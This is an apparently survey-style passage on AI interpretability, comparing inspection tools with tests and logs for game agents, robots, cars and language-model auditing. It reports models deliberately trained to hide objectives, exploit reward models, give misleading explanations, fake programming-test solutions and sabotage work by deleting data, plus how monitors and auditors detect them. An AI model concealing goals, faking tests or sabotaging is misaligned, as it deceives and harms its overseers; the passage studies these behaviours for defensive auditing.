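Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it monitorable. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning had become less monitorable in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, meaning that it is harder to detect what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. Unlike a strict concept bottleneck, an ordinary reasoning model has nothing that forces its actions to follow from the text, so developers can lose this form of inspection without choosing to.

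### How the cost changes with scale

| Design | Largest scale reached | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 8 billion parameters | Concept labels, and possibly some performance |
| Decision tree | Small games and control tasks | Inputs that already have a clear meaning |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Readable reasoning | The largest current models | Training signals that developers don't use |

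The best evidence that the penalty for a concept bottleneck needn't grow with scale comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained models with and without one over a thousandfold range of computing power. The bottleneck took up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, because the list of concepts stayed the same length while the rest of the model grew. They conclude that the bottleneck adds a small, fixed penalty at every scale.

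The results support the claim that the penalty stays small over the range the researchers tested, but they don't establish that it disappears. In the fitted curves, the loss of the models with a bottleneck fell faster as computing power increased, which would mean that the gap eventually closes. The researchers attribute this partly to their smallest models, which were unusually poor because the concept list took up most of their parameters. Steerling-8B itself had a loss of 2.72, worse than the 2.61 that their main formula predicted from the smaller models.

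Madsen and colleagues compared the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with models from other groups. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size averaged about 58. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, while five other models averaged about 45. Madsen and colleagues point out that the six models in the first comparison had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That could explain all or only part of the gap. To find out, someone would have to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the bottleneck.

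Sparse models also benefit from being larger. When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. That figure compares two sparse models, though, and their main sparse model was eight times as wide in the same part of the network as the dense model that matched it. Their models all have five layers and were trained on children's stories, so the estimate may not hold for an agent that browses the web.

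Neither result removes the need for much more computing power to use weight-sparse models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them to learn what to look for in larger ones. They also suggest training a sparse counterpart of a large model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request, which would take less computing power. Engineers would then understand much less of the model, but they might understand the part that a safety case needs.

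## How far has inspection worked for game agents, robots, cars and aircraft?

Researchers have traced and changed behaviour most precisely in agents that play simple games. These agents' networks are small, and researchers control the whole environment, so they can test a prediction on thousands of new levels. Robots and cars are much harder to study this way.

### Blinding a game agent to one hazard

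In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to play the game (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020). The network receives one small image at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each button and an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin.

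The researchers grouped the activations in one layer into features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate. Several features matched objects in the game, which helped explain some odd changes in the estimate. Once, it fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network had mistaken the crouching character for a buzzsaw. The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually see why. In one failure, an enemy had briefly hidden a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air.

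To check that they had understood the features, the researchers edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to one kind of hazard. If they were right, the agent would start hitting that hazard and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blinded to buzzsaws | Blinded to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
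| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

The edits worked as predicted. The increase in the bottom right corner is probably no exception, since enemies can change direction.

However, the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the edit had produced only about 39% of the increase that full blindness would cause. Further edits did not raise this share above about 50% without damaging the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers hadn't found.

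Hilton and colleagues also found that more of the features were readable when the agent had trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged how many features made sense, without being told how many levels each agent had seen. They rated 4% to 53% of features as making sense in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100,000 levels also completed over 99% of new levels, compared with 62% to 64% for those trained on 100. Varied training might therefore make an agent both easier to inspect and better at its task. But the judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, and the researchers call the idea "highly unproven".

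None of this showed what the agent was trying to reach. During training on CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues later moved it, the trained agents tended to run to the end and ignore the coin. An engineer can correctly identify a feature that responds to coins and still not know what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

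Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside an agent with this kind of fault. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. Predictions of where it would go, based on three measurements of distances in the maze, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

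About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. Eleven of these grids were active where the cheese was. Replacing them with the grids from a maze that had the cheese in a different place changed the agent's preferred move at a key junction in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11% of cases. So the 11 grids mainly carried the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

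Next, the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed all 11 grids. Because these are averages per move, an agent at 0.647 has only about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-move path without deviating.

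Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other mechanisms for tracking the cheese. The edits also did not repair the original fault. The agent sometimes ignored the location targeted by an edit, just as it sometimes ignored the cheese.

### Reading and changing a plan

In both games, researchers found where the network represented objects. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an agent's plan, which is more useful to a debugger. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The character can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planning algorithm or model of how the game works.

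The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations per square. Probes given only a square's 32 activations from a single layer did far better than probes given the board itself, which suggests that the agent had already worked out much of what it was going to do.

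The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers edited them by steering, which meant adding a probe's direction, such as the one for "never", to a square's 32 activations. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" direction to the squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They ran this test on 200 levels with two paths for the agent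 and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the results with those from adding random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe direction | Agent's path: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

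The random directions did surprisingly well on average, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the standard deviation across the five sets was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one set must have worked often. The evidence is strongest for box routes in layer 3, where random directions almost never worked.

These edits made a good agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play on 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent fails all 200 because it pushes the first box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor. When the researchers edited its plan so that it would enter the corridor or push the first box out of the way, it solved levels that it otherwise failed.

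In layer 2, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, but the edit to the box's route did no better than an edit in a random direction. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. An engineer who tried only one layer could therefore have rejected a correct diagnosis.

This was not a general repair, because the researchers already knew how to solve each level. The agent could also solve most of the levels if it waited a few steps before moving, and an engineer could make it wait without using a probe. The probes show that waiting helps because the agent needs the extra computation to extend its plan back from the far end of the corridor.

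This kind of reading was possible partly because the network keeps a separate set of activations for each square. A robot's camera image isn't divided into meaningful squares, and the robot's possible movements are far more varied.

### Repairs guided by explanations

Two recent systems use explanations to improve agents without reading activations at all. They work from an agent's inputs, outputs and rewards.

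Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, call their system LEGIBLE. It works in three steps.

1. Software watches the agent and extracts rules that describe its choices, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".
2. A person describes symmetries in the environment. In Pac-Man, for example, a rule about walls to the north should also apply to walls to the east, so the software writes the matching rules for the other directions.
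3. The software enforces each group of rules while the agent plays, and keeps the groups that increase its reward.

If enforcing the eastern version of a rule helps, the agent had learned what to do in one direction but hadn't applied it in another. The rule then both explains the weakness and corrects it.

The researchers tested LEGIBLE on six Pac-Man levels and five simulated driving tasks. The largest gain was on a driving task called highway-fast, where the average reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8 without retraining. Agents trained for twice as long reached only 74.3. (The paper reports its largest gain as 273%, but a rise from 48.1 to 193.8 is about 303%.) The gain was much smaller at a simulated intersection, where the average reward rose from 11.5 to 12.7.

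The explanations' contribution is less clear. Tappler and colleagues also generated random rules with lengths and values typical of the extracted rules. In three of the five driving tasks, a larger share of the random rule sets than of the extracted ones exposed weaknesses. They compared their final agents with the originals and with agents that had trained for longer, but not with agents guided by the best random rules. That comparison would show whether the rules need to come from the agent's own behaviour or searching through enough simple rules would work.

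*SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that control mobile networks. One of them chooses the quality of a video stream as the connection changes. Giving it forecasts of the available bandwidth had raised its average bitrate by only 1.8%. SIA translates each measurement into a short description, such as "high, but forecast to drop", and calculates how strongly the agent's choices depend on each input.

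This revealed an error in how the designers had arranged the inputs. The agent received two lists of eight numbers. The bandwidth list held three past values, the current value and four forecasts. The list for throughput, the speed of recent downloads, held seven past values and the current one. The agent had learned to rely on the first two bandwidth forecasts, the fifth and sixth numbers in that list. It also relied most on the sixth number in the throughput list, but that was a measurement from two steps in the past.

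The researchers gave all the related inputs the same layout and trained a new agent. Its bitrate was 9.0% higher and its reward 3.4% higher than those of an agent without forecasts. The new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model, so the new layout may account for only part of the gain.

SIA also exposed a fault in the reward for an agent that decides which users an antenna should serve. Part of the reward measured fairness, using the total data each user had received so far. Once those totals were large, a single decision barely affected the fairness score. The agent could therefore make choices that caused interference without losing much reward.

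In a third task, dividing network capacity among different kinds of traffic, SIA replaces the agent's action when past records suggest that another action would do sufficiently better. This increased the reward by 25.7% over the same agent without the replacements, compared with 1.8% for an earlier explanation tool called EXPLORA. Some of the improvement may come from forecasts that SIA uses but the original agent didn't have.

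Neither result establishes that one kind of explanation is better for repairs than another. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for comparing them.

### Steering robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the toy in the basket", and controls a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts such as "slow" remain in the model after this training and still affect how the robot moves.

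They looked at individual neurons. In the part of each layer that they studied, neuron i has an activation aᵢ, which changes with the input, and a fixed list of numbers wᵢ. The output is the sum

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The researchers could see which tokens each list made more likely. If the top tokens for a neuron were mostly words about slowness, they labelled it "slow". To steer the robot, they fixed the activations of a group of such neurons at a chosen value. This needed no extra training data, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a lot, and robot data is expensive to collect.

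The first test used a simulated robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On ten tasks that involved moving objects, activating "fast" neurons produced movements that were 27.73% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. This compares the two kinds of steering with each other, so it doesn't show how either differs from no steering. The researchers describe the effect as consistent, but the effect sizes range from −0.091 to 1.419, which suggests that at least one comparison went slightly in the wrong direction.

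They then used a real UR5 robot arm with another open model, π0-FAST. The model couldn't control this arm without further training, so they trained it on 75 recordings of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate. The movements varied in height and speed, but the instructions didn't mention this.

The "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, and the "slow" neurons made the predicted movements smaller. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. The researchers suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. Steering worked better than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction. AxBench found the reverse for text, where prompting easily outperformed steering.

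In the speed test, the real arm always followed the unsteered model, and the researchers only calculated what the model would have done under each kind of steering. This made the comparison fair, because every version received the same images. But the test can't show what would happen if the robot moved slowly for a whole task, when each movement would change the camera's next image.

The experiments measured the height and size of movements. A robot can move slowly without putting the toy in the right place, so an engineer would also need to count completed tasks. Häon and colleagues acknowledge that a group of neurons might mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". They also found that a neuron's meaning could change between models and tasks.

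#### Newer work on robot models

Later researchers have started from the robot's behaviour instead of from words that may only sound relevant. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a method that extracts events from recordings of the robot, then scores SAE features by how well they match those events. The paper also warns that a robot model's features may not be clean concepts that carry over to other tasks.

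*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 500 task attempts and looked for features associated with success or failure. A feature associated with failure could let a robot stop before it drops something, but an engineer would still have to test whether the feature causes the failure or only accompanies it.

Results may not transfer between robot models either. Many newer models have a separate network, called an action expert, that turns the main model's output into movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two such models by changing the instruction and swapping activations inside the action expert. The two differed in how sensitive they were to changes in language. A robot that appears to follow instructions might be relying mostly on visual input, and an engineer would have to check this separately for each design.

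### What engineers can check in a self-driving car

Suppose a self-driving car brakes on an empty road. If separate parts of its system list nearby objects, predict their movements and plan the route, an engineer can check each part's output. A pedestrian on the list who wasn't on the road would point to a fault in perception. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn camera images into driving decisions, and it may have no such list to check. Companies disagree about whether this matters.

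Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, favours separate components. In 2017 its researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that includes a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind may still accelerate at up to a during the ρ seconds it takes to react, and then it brakes at b or harder.

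If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. An engineer can check every moment of a recorded journey against this figure. Like a proof about a decision tree, this check can't detect a car that the perception system missed.

Tesla has gone furthest in the other direction. It said in its release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, that one end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in 2025 that fixed boundaries between components lose information. Choosing whether to drive through a puddle or briefly cross into an empty oncoming lane, for example, is hard to reduce to a list of objects and rules. He also said that Tesla's network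 can produce readable outputs for debugging, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space.

In 2024 Wayve, a British company that also uses end-to-end learning, announced LINGO-2, an experimental model that both drives and explains its driving in words. An explanation such as "slowing for a cyclist" is easy to read, but like any model's account of itself, it may not give the real reason.

In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a driving system whose components it trains together and which pass learned numerical representations to one another. The components also produce structured descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo says it uses to check the car's plans while it drives and to build simulations.

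A readable output is most useful for debugging if the driving decision depends on it. In a strict sequence of components, the planner receives only the list of objects, so an engineer can delete a falsely detected pedestrian, rerun the planner and see whether the car still brakes. If a network produces the list only as an additional output, deleting the pedestrian doesn't affect the braking, even when the same mistake caused it. If the planner receives both the list and other learned information, as Waymo's account suggests, the deletion could remove all, part or none of the mistake's effect. This is similar to the leakage problem in concept bottlenecks.

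All four companies are describing products they want to sell. Comparing their crash rates wouldn't settle the argument, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and where they are allowed to drive. A better test would be to plant the same faults in both kinds of system and measure how often engineers find and fix them.

### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

Aviation has gone further than the car industry in defining who needs an explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its non-binding guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal for AI trustworthiness, a step towards making such expectations part of the regulatory system.

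The 2024 guidance describes two kinds of explainability, the first for people who build, approve or investigate a system. A company seeking approval should identify these people, state what each of them needs to understand, and document the methods that will provide it. The system should also monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and record enough data for investigators to explain its behaviour afterwards. The monitoring requirement resembles the "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended, but the system also checks the limits during use.

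The second kind is for pilots and other users. The company should show that explanations are clear, relevant, timely and suitably detailed. They should help the user decide whether to accept the system's recommendations.

Suppose a system tells a pilot to climb to avoid another aircraft. The pilot has a few seconds and may need only the other aircraft's position and the system's confidence in its advice. If the advice is wrong, an investigator will want the sensor data, the exact version of the network and a record of whether the situation was within the network's approved limits, because the fault would be very hard to find from only what the pilot saw. Showing the pilot all of that information in those few seconds would be dangerous.

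The guidance leaves the choice of explanation method to the company. Recordings and input monitors could meet some of these objectives without anyone examining the network's activations. If a company uses a probe or an SAE to explain a decision, it also has to justify relying on that tool, and the game and robot experiments suggest this could be difficult. Even in CoinRun, where researchers could test an edit on 10,000 levels, they found only some of the ways the network detected a buzzsaw.

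## Does looking inside find faults that tests and logs miss?

Most of the repairs described so far began after somebody noticed a fault. Engineers saw a web agent try to use search boxes that weren't there, or saw Claude answer in Russian, and then examined the model's internals to find out why. The case for building inspectable agents would be stronger if white-box tools also revealed faults nobody had noticed. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by planting faults in models and measuring who can find them.

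### What a fair comparison needs

The alternative to looking inside is to run tests and read traces. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that engineers should debug from traces, because any agent can produce one, even if it is built on a rented model. For many failures, only the trace shows what went wrong. An agent might misread an instruction at the first step and get stuck in a loop much later, and its final output would show only that it had failed.

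Huo and colleagues also admit that testing agents is hard. There is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough, and a single trace can exceed 100,000 tokens. In open-source agent projects, only about 7% to 8% of tests check requirements such as security or speed.

To compare interpretability with tests and logs, researchers need models with known faults, since otherwise they can't count the faults that both methods missed. Both methods should get the same budget of time, queries and computing power. The score should depend on whether someone found or fixed the fault, because an explanation can be convincing without helping anyone do either.

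For a fair comparison, the investigators without access to internals also have to be skilled. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that good prompting alone may expose a model's fault. If an investigator with a white-box tool finds such a fault, the tool may not have helped.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The objective involved reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

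To win, a team had to work out that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their mistakes. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in a savoury recipe, was not enough.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data won, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, lost. This suggests that access helps, but not whether the weights or the data made the difference. Four teams is also a very small sample, and no team can play twice because it would already know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model for others to investigate (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

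AI agents can play the game repeatedly because each run starts without memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so its win rate may overstate its ability.

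The interpretability tool in those runs was an SAE, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues question what it contributed. Agents could win when the SAE's training data included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for those documents.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 faults

The 2025 game used only one planted fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each fault, they made four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned the fault from example conversations and two from documents that described it. They then trained one model in each pair mildly against confessing and the other more strongly, also using confessions as examples of what not to say.

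The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted fault. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

Three of the tools changed how the investigator could prompt the target. Prefilling let the investigator write the first words of the target's answer. User sampling had the target write the user's next message. Text completion gave the target plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. The researchers also tested versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all.

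| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools clearly helped with only one group of models, those that had learned the fault from documents and had mild training against confessing. For that group, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned the fault from conversations and had the same mild training. For models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

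No tool improved success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The 58.0% for text completion also depends heavily on the easier models. Text completion reached more than 80% on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how they learned the fault.

The comparison was uneven because the 25,000-token limit counted only what the investigator wrote, not the helper model's work. Several white-box tools had a different disadvantage, because they read the target's activations on only 50 general prompts. One planted fault made the target give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and no white-box tool helped to find it. If none of the 50 prompts came from someone at Anthropic, the activations may have contained little sign of the fault. User sampling with a helper found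 it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the targets wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

#### Why informative tools didn't help the investigator

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't lead to more wins. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- **The investigator didn't use the tool well.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have said anyway.
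- **The tool distracted it.** Steering a target towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time following these up. A similar problem arose with summaries from Petri, an automated tester. Investigators that read them questioned the target about a third as often as those without the tool.
- **It couldn't turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.** One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. An SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

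A more capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes. SAEs sometimes helped even this investigator. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised its success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But two of the black-box tools with helper models reached 15 in 16 on the same model.

### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

Anthropic's researchers reused the 2025 game to test NLAs, which turn activations into text. This time they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original game. It won if its report established that the target had learned that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models.

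Anthropic reports that investigators without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's text described this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected it to the target's other habits.

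When the investigator could search the training data, the NLA's value depended on which data it had:

- With data from every stage of training, an NLA still raised the win rate.
- With data from only the first stage, which included the documents about the invented paper, search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

Investigators did better with data from only the first stage than with all the data. When they had all of it, they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mostly searched there. An engineer who has the data and a good idea of where to look may therefore not need an NLA.

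Some of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located the reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the NLA's output mentioned individual habits but not the idea behind them. An engineer auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. That seems reasonable, but it makes the NLA harder to compare fairly with older tools.

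Even with these advantages, the investigator failed at least 85% of the time, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the investigator found. The investigator also had to deal with details the NLA invented. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, NLA explanations are right about 64% of the time on general topics, but only 24% of the time on specific quotations or numbers.

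### Pando: ten examples and one tool

Zhong and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled test. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy. Each case listed ten facts, such as whether logging was on and how risky the request was, and the hidden rule depended on one to four of them.

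Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Others learned to give confident explanations based on facts that their decision rule didn't use. For example, a model that based its decision on whether logging was off might instead cite whether the user had access to tools. The remaining models had no training in explaining themselves.

Each investigator saw the same ten cases with the model's decisions, and at most one other kind of information. A language model used this information to guess the rule, and a second model applied the guess to the other 90 cases. The table shows the percentage of those 90 decisions that the second model predicted correctly.

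| Information besides the ten cases | Truthful explanations | No training to explain | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

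Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When its explanations were misleading, using them gave worse results than ignoring them, and relevance patching improved on using the ten cases alone by 3.7 points. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement in any of the three conditions.

The gradient methods probably worked because they measure how much a fact affects the decision. Most of the other tools mainly reflected which facts were in the text, whether or not the model used them. Relevance patching was particularly good at identifying the facts in the rule. On a measure that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones, it scored 78.4% for models with no training to explain themselves, compared with 61.6% for the ten cases alone. Its lead in predicting decisions was smaller, because the investigator also had to guess details such as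 how high a risk score had to be.

The SAE result is surprising because Zhong and colleagues ranked the features by gradient, much as OpenAI's researchers did when they found the "provocative" feature. One possible reason for the result is that the SAE was trained on the original Gemma model and had no feature for a rule the model learned later. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, were looking for a broad tendency that the model already represented.

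A program with no access to internals did almost as well as relevance patching, the best white-box tool. It considered many decision trees that fitted the ten cases and let them vote on each new case. When the explanations were misleading, it scored 78.5% and relevance patching scored 78.7%. The program knew that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which an engineer wouldn't know about a real agent. Still, some of the benefit of looking inside came from making up for a language model's poor use of the examples.

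Relevance patching's lead also shrank as the number of cases grew. With only three cases, it led by about 10 points when models gave no explanation or a misleading one. White-box access is therefore most valuable when only a few cases can be tested. The hardest rules had four facts and so 16 possible paths, too many for ten cases to cover, and even relevance patching predicted only 60.8% of those decisions correctly.

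### Probes in a product

Companies also have to consider the cost of running a tool on every request. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on SAE features, including on prompts unlike those in the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. Simpler methods also did better at detection in AxBench and the tool-call experiments.

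In January 2026, DeepMind researchers described probes for detecting attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, so the researchers had to change the probes' design and train them on more varied data. They got the best accuracy with little computation by pairing a probe with a language model that checks difficult cases. This work informed the probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini.

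An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to have a language model check the requests a probe flags. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and the probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. Blocking every flagged request would annoy thousands of users, but a language model can check them all by reading only about 1% of the traffic. The probe adds very little computation because Gemini has already computed the activations. The 10 harmful requests that the probe missed never reach the second check.

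This is good evidence that white-box monitoring can be practical. It is weaker evidence that such monitoring can find unknown faults, because the engineers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. The fault was also in the user's request, so a tool that read only the text could look for it too.

### Finding flaws in game agents

Explanations can help people spot a flaw planted in an agent. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, which Rachum and colleagues describe, the researchers hid the position of the player's ship from an agent that played Space Invaders. They then showed non-experts counterfactual states, which are altered game screens on which the agent would choose a different action. With these explanations, the share of participants who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

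The effect is large, but participants only had to recognise one conspicuous flaw in a simple game, not repair it. Other user studies have had mixed results. People who could question an agent interactively got better at identifying faulty behaviour, but in one comparison, people who just watched video clips of the agent's most important moments started with more correct hypotheses.

Rachum and colleagues want to measure repairs directly. Their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a coding agent a broken game or control agent and one explanation method. The faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a cooling system trained on summer weather but used in winter. The coding agent can use the explanation method repeatedly, change the code and retrain the broken agent. It then gets a score based on the repaired agent's performance:

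repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

Suppose a healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one earns 40, and the repaired one earns 85. The repair recovers 45 of the 60 lost points, so it scores 0.75. If the coding agent's repair reaches 70 points without any explanation method, it scores 0.5, so the explanations added only 0.25.

The design also includes a control in which the coding agent gets a plain description of the fault. If it still can't repair the broken agent, better explanations alone may not help much. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a symptom that is real but isn't the cause. They haven't yet run the benchmark.

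### Which faults each approach finds

Tests and traces work well for faults that appear in an agent's behaviour, even rarely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used these and the tester's reports to identify all five models correctly within two hours.

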